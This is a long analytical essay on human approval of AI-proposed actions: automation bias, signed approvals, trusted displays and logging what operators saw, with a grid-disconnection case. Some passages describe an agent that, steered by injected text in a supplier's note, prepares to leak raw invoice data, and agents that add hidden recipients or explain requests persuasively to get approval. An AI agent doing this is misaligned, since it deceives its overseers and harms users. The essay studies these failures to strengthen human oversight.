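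Trust in a reliable system is different because it's often reasonable. More than half of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. But people keep trusting a reliable system when it is wrong. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a very reliable but imperfect computer aid in a simulated flight task. People with the aid missed events that it didn't mention, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

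A 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan found the same bias among doctors even after a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for half of the 44 doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose recommendations were all correct. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The trial was small and used written cases, but doctors judging a diagnosis are much closer to their own expertise than a programmer reading an unfamiliar command.

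Reliability also makes errors harder to spot by making them rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target object. People missed the object 7% of the time when it was in half the images, but 30% of the time when it was in one in a hundred. Yan's participants blocked between 40% and 60% of excess actions in a day when seven actions in 18 were excess. An operator who sees one bad request a month would probably do worse. An organisation that makes errors very rare should expect its operators to become worse at catching those that remain.

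### When a quick approval is sound

Defenders of fast approval can argue that if the system is right almost every time, scrutinizing each request closely wastes time, and that a sensible person saves attention for the cases that need it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they do this, checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others.

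The argument can be written as a comparison. Careful review is worth its cost when

share of bad requests × extra share caught by careful review × loss from each > cost of the review

Suppose that one command in a thousand is harmful, that careful reading would catch another 75% of the harmful ones, and that reading a command takes 30 seconds, or 50 cents of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. Careful reading is then worthwhile only if a harmful command costs more than about $670. Approving commands without careful reading is therefore rational when the worst they can do is spoil a few scratch files. If a request could leave a hospital without power, the loss is so large that careful review is worthwhile even when harmful requests are extremely rare.

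The comparison is fair only if the person who saves the time also bears the loss. At Cigna they were different people. Muney said that reviewing a claim can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth, and that the list let the company cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny. But a patient whose claim Cigna wrongly refused had to pay the bill or appeal, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed over a $350 blood test. Cigna refused again and paid only after an outside reviewer ruled on the case, seven months after the test.

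It is unclear whether the quick denials were mostly correct. ProPublica reports that a congressional committee chair, writing to Cigna about them after the investigation, cited a reversal rate of about 80% for certain appealed denials in another part of its business. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so most of the denials that nobody appealed may have been correct. If 5% of denials were appealed, an 80% reversal rate would establish errors in only 4% of all denials. A company that defends its denials as usually right ought to have checked a random sample of them, and nothing in the published records suggests that Cigna did.

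The Israeli army did carry out such a check, according to +972. Officers examined several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand and found it about 90% accurate at identifying people linked to Hamas, after which the army let officers adopt its lists. An officer identified as B., quoted by Common Dreams, said that people did checks at first but later needed to spend only a few seconds verifying a target. This is the "usually right" defence, but the accuracy figure counts against it. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* reports that the remaining 10% included people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none at all.

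On those figures, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked would be wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male catches an error only if the system has marked a woman. It does not catch the error when the system marks a man who merely shares a name with a militant or used to own the militant's phone. So if the officers' account is accurate, the human check could hardly reduce the error rate, and the approval added little to the system's output beyond the approver's name.

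The same holds whenever approvals are fast and the defence rests on the system's accuracy. If 10% of requests are bad and the approver catches 13.6% of them, as the testers did, about 8.8% of the requests that get through are still bad. A company could reasonably accept this error rate and let the machine act under a mandate that somebody senior would have to answer for. But nearly all of the accuracy comes from the machine, so the company can't reasonably describe the result as a human decision on each request.

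Earlier review is a stronger defence. An operator who studied the load forecast at noon and talked to the hospital may need only two seconds at 14:03 to approve the disconnection she expected. A programmer who has read and corrected an agent's plan can quickly approve the steps that follow from it, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that many people do read them. In such cases the person did the thinking before the request arrived. Anyone who relies on this defence has to be able to identify the earlier review and show that the request matched what the person had reviewed. Cigna's doctors couldn't do that, because the earlier work had gone into a list of procedures and no one had looked at the individual patient's case.

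Programmers often review afterwards instead. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% said they check an agent's changes by hand, and 52.3% said they look at the result once the agent has finished. Reviewing afterwards works if mistakes can be reversed. In the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the harm was permanent in 40% of the cases where the outcome was known. Examples included lost files with no backup and leaked passwords. Reviewing a power cut afterwards would show the grid company what went wrong, but it would not help the hospital.

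Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible, but in Anthropic's own experiment, people who had already answered fifty prompts let about 95% of the dangerous commands through, and a high-stakes change can easily come after that many prompts.

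## Recording what the operator was shown

People sometimes approve requests without judging them because the screen shows them little information. A company that improves its screens will want to prove it later, so it needs a record of what the operator was shown when she signed. In the grid case, the operator's signature covers a hash of the request, and the record doesn't include what her console displayed.

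Suppose the grid company fixes this. The AI system now writes a 1,800-word report for every disconnection, with the load forecast, the alternatives and the buildings affected. The console displays a one-screen summary with a link to the full report. One proposed cut lasts six hours. Page four of the report contains the fact that the district's hospital has generator fuel for only five, but the summary omits it.

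Weeks later, the company tells the auditor that the operator "had the information". That could mean any of four things:

- the information existed, because the report contained the fuel figure before she signed;
- the console displayed it;
- she saw it, meaning that she looked at the figure and noticed it;
- she understood it, meaning that she realised the hospital would lose power for the last hour.

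The evidence gets harder to obtain further down the list. To prove the report existed, it is enough that the signed data include its hash, that an outside service timestamps the signature, and that the company keeps the report so that someone can recompute the hash. Proving that the report was displayed takes a record from the software that drew the screen and a reason to trust that software. Evidence that she saw the figure has to come from observing her. Evidence that she understood has to come from something she would probably have done differently if she hadn't, such as answering a question correctly or refusing a bad request.

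The claims don't always come in that order. An operator who phoned the hospital may have learned about the fuel and arranged a delivery without opening the report.

### What you see is what you sign

Cryptographers use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that a signature cover exactly what the signer saw. Ordinary computers don't guarantee this, as Schneier objected. The usual solution has three steps:

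1. A trusted display, meaning a screen that only protected software can draw on, shows the text.
2. The person confirms on the same device, so that no other program can press the button for her.
3. The device signs the text it displayed, together with a nonce from whoever will check the signature. The checker compares the signed text with the action it is about to carry out.

Payment law contains a simple version of this idea. Under the European rule for remote payments, as summarised in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), the code that authenticates a payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either must invalidate the code. A thief who intercepts a code for a €40 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €4,000 elsewhere.

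A browser can do much of this. With an ordinary passkey, a bank could put the payment details into the challenge that the passkey signs, but nothing requires the browser to show them to the customer. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft from the web standards body, requires the browser to display the details itself, in a way that a malicious website can't bypass, and to include them in the signed data. The signed fields include the payee, the total and the payment card, which the bank can check against the payment it is about to make. W3C has linked this to the European rule and reported that Chrome and Edge support it.

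The draft also has the browser record when the picture of the customer's card doesn't load. The browser signs an empty address in its place, so the bank can tell that the customer didn't see it. A control room could sign a record like this when a chart or weather feed fails to load. For automated tests, the draft defines a mode in which the browser skips the confirmation screen and continues as if someone had seen and accepted the details. An auditor of a similar console would want evidence that no such mode was on.

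The browser still runs on an ordinary operating system, and a program that controls the operating system could interfere with what the browser displays. Android Protected Confirmation, which some phones have supported since Android 9, is meant to work even if the operating system is compromised. According to Android's documentation for phone makers, the display program and the part that controls the signing key are both in the trusted execution environment, an area of the phone's processor that is isolated from the operating system.

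The app gets a nonce from the bank. The protected program displays a short message, such as a question about sending $500 to a named person. If the user agrees, the phone combines the displayed text with the nonce and signs them together, using a key that works only after such a confirmation. The bank checks the signature, the nonce, the text and a certificate showing that the key has this restriction.

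Android warns app developers that the user has confirmed only the displayed text in the package. An app can include extra data, but the bank must never assume that this data matches the text. The grid company could easily make this mistake by displaying "Disconnect district 7 for six hours?" and putting the hash of the 1,800-word report in the extra data. The operator's signature would then cover a report that the phone never displayed. Displaying the hash would not help, because nobody can tell what a report says from a 64-character code.

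The phone's hardware establishes that the text was displayed and that someone confirmed it, but descriptions of this technology tend to claim more. According to Android's *ConfirmationPrompt*, a reference page for programmers, a positive response indicates with high confidence that the user "has seen the given text". Android's *Protected confirmation implementation*, which is guidance for phone makers, says that the user "has read and confirmed" the transaction. For a ten-word question, the difference between confirming the text and having read it is small, since a person who finds the right button has probably looked at the screen. It would be much larger for a long report, but the system rejects text above a certain length.

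The future of Protected Confirmation is uncertain. OmniROM's *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a copy of a change to Android's code, marked the feature for retirement because few app developers used it and phone makers had to maintain a lot of device-specific display code inside the protected area, which was expensive. The change's description acknowledged that the more common alternatives were less secure. A later change, OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, undid this to fix an "inadvertent partial deprecation", and the programmers' reference page carried no retirement notice in February 2026. The feature remains available to programmers, but only on some phones. It may also fail while accessibility services are running, so an operator who relies on a screen reader might have to approve by a less protected route.

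The EU's eIDAS regulation requires less. Devices that create "qualified" signatures, the regulation's highest grade, must not alter the data to be signed or prevent the signer from seeing it before signing. They don't have to display the data themselves, so a chip card with no screen can comply and leave the display to the computer it is plugged into.

Even a good trusted display is of little use to an auditor who can't tell whether the signer used it. Two decades ago the EU had a specification called FINREAD for card readers that were supposed to ensure that people had read what they signed. In *Misc AADS & X9.59 Discussions*, a collection of mailing-list posts, Wheeler and Wheeler (2004) pointed out that the signed message contained no proof that anyone had used a FINREAD reader. A label outside the signed data wouldn't prove it either, because anyone could have added it.

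They saw two remedies, which were to make the key work only with trusted terminals, roughly as Android restricts its keys, or to include in every signed message unforgeable evidence of the terminal used. Without such evidence, the argument also fails if the key has ever signed something its owner didn't read, such as the random challenge in a login, because an attacker could disguise a document as a challenge. The grid company should therefore give its operator one key for logging in and another that only signs approvals on the trusted display.

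### Approvals for AI agents

AI agents make the display problem worse because the program asking for permission often also writes the request. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects against a compromised agent only if the agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs. The ten agent toolkits they audited did not meet this standard by default. By their reading, none produces a signed approval record that an outsider could verify, and in some the action that runs can differ from the one a person approved.

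Their own design puts a gateway on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. The gateway converts the requested action into a standard form, computes its hash and uses the form to draw an approval card that lists every recipient and setting. The user reads the card on a phone, which signs data containing the hash. The gateway then runs its stored copy of the action, and refuses if the agent sends different details. The agent's explanation appears on the card only in a box marked as untrusted.

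To compare displays, the researchers had 15 language models act as approvers. In one case, a user had asked for a report to go to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved when they saw only the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, and all 15 refused when they saw the card. Across 23 bad requests, the models refused 30% with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests with the card and none with the descriptions. Most of those refusals happened because the test messages contained placeholder text, which the card showed and the descriptions didn't.

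No people took part, so the figures are weak evidence of how human operators would behave. They do establish that the descriptions often lacked the information needed to refuse, which operators could not have recovered by paying closer attention.

The researchers also simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. For this approver, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the card, the same rate as with the agent's description alone. When they removed the agent's explanation from the card, the rate fell to 5%. A record of what the operator saw should therefore include the whole screen, including any reassuring text from the machine, because that text may have persuaded her.

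Another simulated approver saw only the payee and amount, in the style of the payment rule, and let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% with the full card. Those two fields describe a payment well, but an email also has a subject, a body and other recipients. For a power cut, the display would have to include at least the district, the duration and anyone who depends on the supply.

The formal proofs for this design depend on assumptions that closely match the four claims. If the right person enrolled the key, the researchers can prove that the key signed one exact action, even if the page showing the card can't be trusted. To prove that the person approved that action, they have to assume that the page displayed the right card, because phones don't show the data that a passkey signs. They also have to assume that the person decided from the card and ignored the agent's explanation.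 Cryptography can't guarantee either assumption, though a trusted display would support the first.

An exact description of an action can still leave out its consequences. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

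They tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules. The first screen gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details. The third also showed the user's original rule and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put a statement of the consequence directly above the buttons, with links to the steps behind it.

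| Screen | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Rule and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence probably helped further, but the sample was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, the last two screens differed by about 8 percentage points, with a plausible range from 20 points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and half of the requests they reviewed were bad, a far higher share than most operators face.

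The results also give an auditor a reason to check which screen the operator saw. With the short description, people approved harmless requests about 1.7 times as often as bad ones (110 of 120 against 66 of 120). With the consequence stated, they did so about 3.6 times as often (103 against 29). If one request in twenty is bad and these ratios carry over, an approval lowers the chance that the request is bad from 5% to about 3.1% with the short description and to about 1.5% with the consequence stated, although the signatures would be equally valid.

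A statement of consequences can itself be wrong or incomplete. In a separate test, the monitoring program that would write these statements identified 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as undetermined. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 bad requests both with and without the statement, perhaps because one sentence was too short to explain the chain. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people notice a false statement, and they say that study is needed. If the grid operator's summary leaves out the hospital's fuel, she can read it carefully, understand all of it and still cut the hospital's power.

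### The grid record with the report in it

The company now adds four items to the data that the operator signs. The table shows what each item establishes if the signature and its timestamp are valid.

| Item | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the 1,800-word report | This exact report existed when she signed | Whether she opened it, scrolled to page four or read it |
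| Copy of the summary screen | The console recorded this as its display | Whether the display really matched, and whether she looked at it |
| Version of the forecasting model | The system named this version as the source | Whether that version really ran, and whether she knew its weaknesses |
| Stated uncertainty: 70% chance of overload | The system gave this figure | Whether the figure was accurate, and what she took it to mean |

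Together, these items give an auditor good evidence that the company produced a report, that the report contained the fuel figure, and that the summary left it out. The omission helps excuse the operator's mistake and counts against the company's design. The old record held only a hash of the request, so it couldn't have revealed the omission.

The saved copy of the summary is only as reliable as the software that made it. Displaying the summary on a separate trusted device would help. Storing the data behind the screen and the version of the display software would also help, because the auditor could then recreate the screen and compare it with the saved copy.

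The model version is more useful if the record also holds the model's inputs and a hash of the model file, because the auditor can then rerun the forecast. Checking the 70% is harder, because if the operator approves the cut, the transformer never faces the full load and nobody finds out whether it would have failed. The auditor can see what happens without a cut only when an operator refuses a request, and there may be few refusals.

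Keeping the report and a picture of the screen takes little storage. The report is about 11 kilobytes as plain text, and the picture is perhaps 300. At 200 requests a day, they add up to about 23 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Not keeping the report would be a worse mistake than keeping too much, because a hash without its document proves only that some data existed.

An attacker would want to know a hospital's fuel stocks or a grid's weak points, so the company can keep the documents and lodge only their hashes with an outside party. However, a hash doesn't protect information that outsiders can guess. If the uncertainty is a whole percentage, there are only 101 possible values, and anyone with the hash could hash them all and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each item before hashing it and keeping that number with the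 document. Hashing each item separately also lets the company show an auditor the summary without releasing the report.

### Scroll logs and eye tracking

The console could also record whether the operator opened the report and how far she scrolled. This is most useful as evidence that she didn't read the report. If she never opened it, she almost certainly didn't read it on that console, although she might have had a printed copy. Scrolling to the end is weaker evidence that she read it, because she may have been looking for a button.

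Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of operators who read the report scroll to the end, that 40% of those who don't read it also do, and that the auditor starts with a 0.5 probability that a particular operator read it. A log showing that she reached the end raises that probability to 0.69, and a log showing that she didn't lowers it to 0.14.

A company might then lock the approve button until the operator has scrolled to the end. In 2004, Wheeler and Wheeler described online contracts that did something similar, with boxes to tick at various points in the text. Some people may read more as a result. But once everyone has to scroll, those who read and those who don't leave the same log, so the log doesn't change an auditor's estimate of whether the operator read the text. Optional scrolling is better evidence because a careless operator can skip it.

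Eye tracking is better evidence that the operator saw the figure, but people can look at something without noticing it. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for signs of cancer and inserted a picture of a gorilla into one of the scans. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. These were experts examining the kind of image they are trained to read. A record that the operator looked at page four of a report would be even weaker evidence that they had compared five hours of fuel with a six-hour cut.

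Constant eye tracking also has drawbacks, starting with equipment that needs calibrating. The data would show where soldiers looked at a weapons console, but it can also reveal fatigue, illness and much else about them, which gives them good reason to object.

Eye tracking is more useful for testing screens than for checking individual approvals. The grid company could track a dozen operators' eyes as they work through practice requests, to find out which parts of the summary and the report they never look at. If hardly anyone reaches page four, the company should move the fuel figure from there to the summary, next to the approve button.

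## Recording time, alternatives and reasons

From the report and the copy of the screen in the record, the auditor can tell that the hospital's fuel figure was on page four and missing from the summary, but not whether the operator weighed anything. The company could log three more things that bear on this: how long she took, what else she could have chosen, and why she chose as she did.

### Twelve seconds

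The console can log when it opens a report for the operator. This is a better starting point for timing her review than 13:49, when the request arrived, because a request may wait in a queue unseen. Suppose the report opened at 14:02:55 and she signed at 14:03:07, 12 seconds later.

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimated from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, and that most read between 175 and 300. The 1,800-word report takes 7.5 minutes to read at 240 words a minute and six minutes at 300. In 12 seconds, the operator could have read about 48 words. She would have needed to read 9,000 words a minute to finish the report, and Brysbaert cites a review that found reading at more than 1,000 words a minute impossible without a severe loss of understanding.

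The valid approval left the auditor with a 0.59 probability that the operator understood the request. Assume for now that the operator could only have learned the facts from the report. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that operators who understand a request sign within 12 seconds 1% of the time, and those who don't understand it do so 50% of the time. Signing within 12 seconds then has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02, which lowers the auditor's probability from 0.59 to about 0.03.

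If she had taken ten minutes or more, as 70% of operators who understand would and 20% of those who don't, the ratio would be 3.5 and the probability would rise only to about 0.83. A short time is strong evidence against understanding because there is a limit to how fast people can read. A long time is weaker evidence for it, since an operator can leave a report open while she deals with another alarm.

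Studies of online consent forms show that a very short reading time is good evidence that someone hasn't read a document. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked students to sign up to a fictitious social network. The terms of service took about 16 minutes to read, but the median student spent 14 seconds on them, and 98% missed planted clauses, one of which demanded a first-born child as payment. Their follow-up, *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), recorded an average of 81 seconds on the terms among 500 people aged 50 and over. More than four in five accepted them, including a clause that required users to give up a kidney.

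Longer times are harder to interpret. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed such a defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes probably went on the repair, so the gap overstates the difference in review time.

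In 65 of 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory test, but they fixed the defect in only 28. They often reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In five cases they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't see what it meant. A log of ten active minutes could therefore come from someone who fixed the defect or someone who missed it.

The company has a reason to exaggerate the review time, so the auditor may not want to rely on the console's clock. Two outside timestamps can establish a minimum. The console has its display record timestamped as soon as the report opens, then fetches a second timestamp just before signing and includes it in the signed data. At least the time between the two must have passed, although the console could have displayed the report with no one there.

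An auditor can also check whether careful review was possible. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the number of items multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the time the reviewers have. It cites evidence that patent examiners who have fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, with lower average validity. If each of the grid company's 200 daily requests came with an 1,800-word report, reading them all would take 25 hours a day. A company with one operator on duty at a time could not claim that somebody read every report, whatever its individual logs show.

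### Briefings, experts and forced delays

The most common innocent explanation for a quick signature is probably that the operator already knew about the request. Suppose three in ten of the operators who understand a request were briefed earlier in the day, and half of those sign within 12 seconds. The chance that an operator who understands the request approves it within 12 seconds is then about 0.15 instead of 0.01, and the auditor's probability that the operator understood falls to 0.30 rather than 0.03.

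The company can support its claim that briefings happen by logging which version of the report the operator opened at noon and for how long, and linking that entry to the approval. The console should also show what has changed since she read it. If the noon version proposed a four-hour cut, she may have rightly concluded that five hours of generator fuel was enough. By 14:03 the proposal was for six hours, which the fuel would not cover, and a good briefing at noon would have made her more likely to approve it quickly.

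Experts, by contrast, are fast because they recognise familiar types of situation. In the 1980s Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options, instead taking the first course of action that seemed workable for that type of situation. An experienced grid operator might likewise look for three numbers in a report and ignore the rest, so prose reading speed doesn't show how long she needs. In 2009 Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had been sceptical of expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people can learn from feedback. Voltage adjustments meet both conditions, because the operator sees the result within minutes. Precautionary disconnections don't, because nobody learns whether the transformer would have failed. Expertise is therefore a good explanation for two-second approvals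 of routine requests but a poor one for this approval.

Better screens can also shorten careful review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded. With an AI aid, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster. But in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), every form of AI assistance tested made raters slower. The company therefore has to measure how long careful operators take on each screen, and measure again whenever it changes the design.

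Locking the approve button for eight minutes would guarantee the time, so the recorded time would no longer be evidence that the operator read the report, just as forced scrolling makes a scroll log useless as evidence. The auditor's probability would return to 0.59. A delay might still be worthwhile if it leads more operators to read the report, which would raise the auditor's starting probability. Waiting eight minutes does little harm when a transformer will overload by evening, but it would defeat the purpose of an air defence system.

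### Options the operator could really take

An approval is better evidence of control if the operator could have done something else. The record can list separately the options the console displayed, those she opened, and those the system would have carried out. A company could easily present a list of displayed options as proof that the operator had a real choice.

Suppose the console offers to cut district 7 for six hours, to rotate two-hour cuts among three districts, or to refuse. The saved screen shows that all three options were displayed, and a click log shows that the operator opened the rotating plan. Neither shows that every option would have worked. One district's switch may have been out for repair, or pressing "refuse" may have only returned the request to the queue until somebody approved it. The record therefore also needs to include the state of the switches at 14:03, and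 the company needs logs of drills in which an operator chose each option and it took effect.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives a longer list of what a person overseeing an agent must be able to do, including modifying a plan, pausing it, revoking the agent's credentials and restoring a safe state. It adds that if an agent takes an irreversible action before asking, the exchange is notification rather than control. An auditor can test for this by comparing the time on the signature with the switch's own log. For example, an approval signed at 14:03 came too late if the switch opened at 14:02.

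A refusal also needs a scope. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. Without that distinction, an operator who refuses the six-hour cut may keep getting reworded versions of the same request until she or a tired colleague says yes.

Some systems let people change a request as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service that offers both plain confirmation and a mode in which the person can change the parameters before the agent continues. An alteration is unusually good evidence of understanding. Suppose one in ten operators who understand a request alter it, for example by shortening the cut to four hours, but only one in a hundred of those who don't. An alteration then raises the auditor's probability that the operator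 understood from 0.59 to 0.94. No alteration lowers it only to 0.57, because most sound requests need no change. With time, by contrast, the rare value is a very short interval, which is evidence against understanding.

How much an operator's choice reveals depends on the console's defaults. In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed, and when they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. If the console preselects "approve", the operator can approve by pressing enter, and that is weaker evidence of her judgment than if she had picked "approve" from an unmarked list. The record should therefore include which option was preselected, the order of the list, and what would have happened if she had done nothing, because if the system goes ahead without an answer, an unattended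 console counts as consent.

Refusing can also be harder on the operator than approving. She might have to fill in a form, phone a supervisor or take the blame if the transformer burns out. The danger to the transformer is a proper reason to approve, and she ought to weigh it. The company created the form and the fear of blame, and it can remove them.

Because refusing has these drawbacks, a bad approval is weaker evidence that the operator didn't understand the request. Earlier, the auditor assumed that an operator who understood a bad request would refuse it nine times in ten, so an approval lowered the probability of understanding from 0.60 to 0.13. If refusing is so unpleasant that operators who understand refuse only half the time, an approval lowers it only to 0.43. The operator may well have known that the cut was wrong and felt unable to stop it. An inquiry that treats her signature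 as proof of carelessness would then blame her for the company's procedures.

### Written reasons and comprehension questions

Asking for a reason might improve the decision and leave evidence of it. The best test so far is *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), a randomised experiment with 129 students. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and the other four had planted flaws, such as a fabricated theory with fictitious references. Half the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the rest also had to write a brief reason each time.

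| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 30.8% |
| Decision and reason | 86% | 41% | 15.6% |

The requirement made students pickier about the flawed suggestions but had no significant effect on how they treated the sound ones. Separate clicks alone seem to do little. In a third group, which could accept everything at once, 32% accepted everything, about the same share as in the group that had to decide item by item. Tao and colleagues caution that real suggestions contain far fewer flaws, so the percentages don't predict everyday behaviour. They also can't tell whether writing the reason helped, or whether the requirement worked because it took longer and made students suspect that something was wrong.

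The reasons were often thin. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly wrote things like "worth adding" or "it's reasonable", and some used the same phrase for several suggestions. Others rejected the fabricated theory only because it contradicted their argument, without noticing that it wasn't real. Without the written reasons, those rejections would have looked like vigilance to an auditor. A specific reason is better evidence that the operator understood the request. An operator who writes "hospital fuel lasts until 19:00, tanker booked for 18:00" has connected two facts, one of which isn't in the report. Suppose 60% of operators who understand a request write something that specific and only 5% of the others do. Such a reason then raises the auditor's probability that the operator understood from 0.59 to about 0.95.

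Structured reasons, which the operator picks from a menu, are faster to record and let the company count how often each applies. But a menu gives the operator the answer, so anyone can choose "transformer at risk", and an operator in a hurry will tend to choose whatever is at the top.

A short comprehension question gives the auditor an answer to mark. The console might ask how long the hospital's generators will last and offer four answers. If operators who understand get it right 95% of the time and the others guess, a correct answer raises the probability that the operator understood from 0.59 to 0.85, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.09. Asking her to type the number would make guessing much harder. The company must write the question from the facts that matter, because the summary omits the fuel and a question generated from it would too.

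Medicine has a spoken version called teach-back, in which doctors ask patients to explain in their own words what they have agreed to. In 2003, Dean Schillinger and colleagues published a study of recorded conversations between doctors and diabetes patients with low health literacy. The doctors checked understanding of only 12% of the new concepts they introduced. Patients whose doctors did check had better blood sugar control, though those doctors may have been better in other ways. In 2010, Aaron Fink and colleagues published a randomised trial of 575 surgical patients, some of whom had to repeat back the details before consenting. Those patients scored about 71% on a test of what they had agreed to, compared with 68% for the rest. The gain was small even though a doctor was there to correct mistakes. A text box that nobody reads until an inquiry can record a misunderstanding without anyone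 correcting it.

A related approach is to make people think before they accept the machine's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several such designs, including a wait before the advice appeared and a requirement to decide first. People followed wrong advice less often than when the advice came with an explanation, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The method doesn't always work. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), which tested defences against manipulative chatbots, people followed 72% of the chatbot's steered recommendations without help and 54% with a plain, well-timed warning. No other version made a significant difference, including those that added a prompt to think.

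According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. The grid console could show the operator the load forecast and the list of affected buildings, then have her sign and timestamp her own choice before it reveals the AI's proposal. The auditor could then see what she thought on her own and whether she changed her mind afterwards. If the console's design guarantees that she hadn't seen the proposal when she signed, the auditor could also rule out that she copied it.

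Asking operators how sure they are adds very little. In 43 tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed a hidden defect and rated their confidence. In 34 of those tasks, they rated it four or five out of five.

### Reasons only for disagreeing

Many organisations ask for a reason only when someone overrides the machine. The Polish job centre clerks worked under such a rule, and hospital prescribing systems often prompt doctors to explain why they are ignoring a drug warning but not why they are following it. A sensible argument for this is that if the machine is right 99 times in 100, overrides are unusual and need explaining, while the machine's report already contains the reason for agreeing.

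Requiring reasons only for disagreement makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, so an operator with a vague doubt has an incentive to suppress it. It also leaves the auditor without a recorded reason when an operator has approved something harmful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements.

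The rule discourages dissent more in some settings than in others. In 2011 Kentucky introduced a presumption that judges would release defendants without money bail if a statistical risk score rated them low or moderate risk, and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that releases rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. A few words were enough to justify a departure, and judges have much more independence than job centre clerks.

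Requiring a reason for each of 200 requests a day would take nearly seven hours at two minutes each. The grid company could instead require a reason for every request that leaves people without power and for a random one in twenty of the rest, which would take about 20 minutes a day. The console should ask after the operator presses approve but before it sends the command, so that she can't tell in advance which requests need careful reading and still has time to withdraw.

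### Once operators know what is logged

The main objection to all of these records is that people will produce whatever the company logs. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975 about statistics that governments use as targets, and it applies at least as well to an operator's console. An operator who knows that quick approvals attract questions can open the report and wait before approving, without reading it. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to look busy. Operators can also use a language model to write a specific, fluent reason from the 1,800-word report in seconds.

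The effect on the evidence can be large. The table starts from the earlier illustrative numbers and shows what changes if half of the operators who don't understand a request, and wouldn't otherwise have left the signal, now fake it.

| Signal in the record | Probability of understanding | The same, with faking |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes or more | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Correct answer to a four-option question | 0.85 | 0.69 |
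| Specific written reason | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Altered request | 0.94 | 0.22 |

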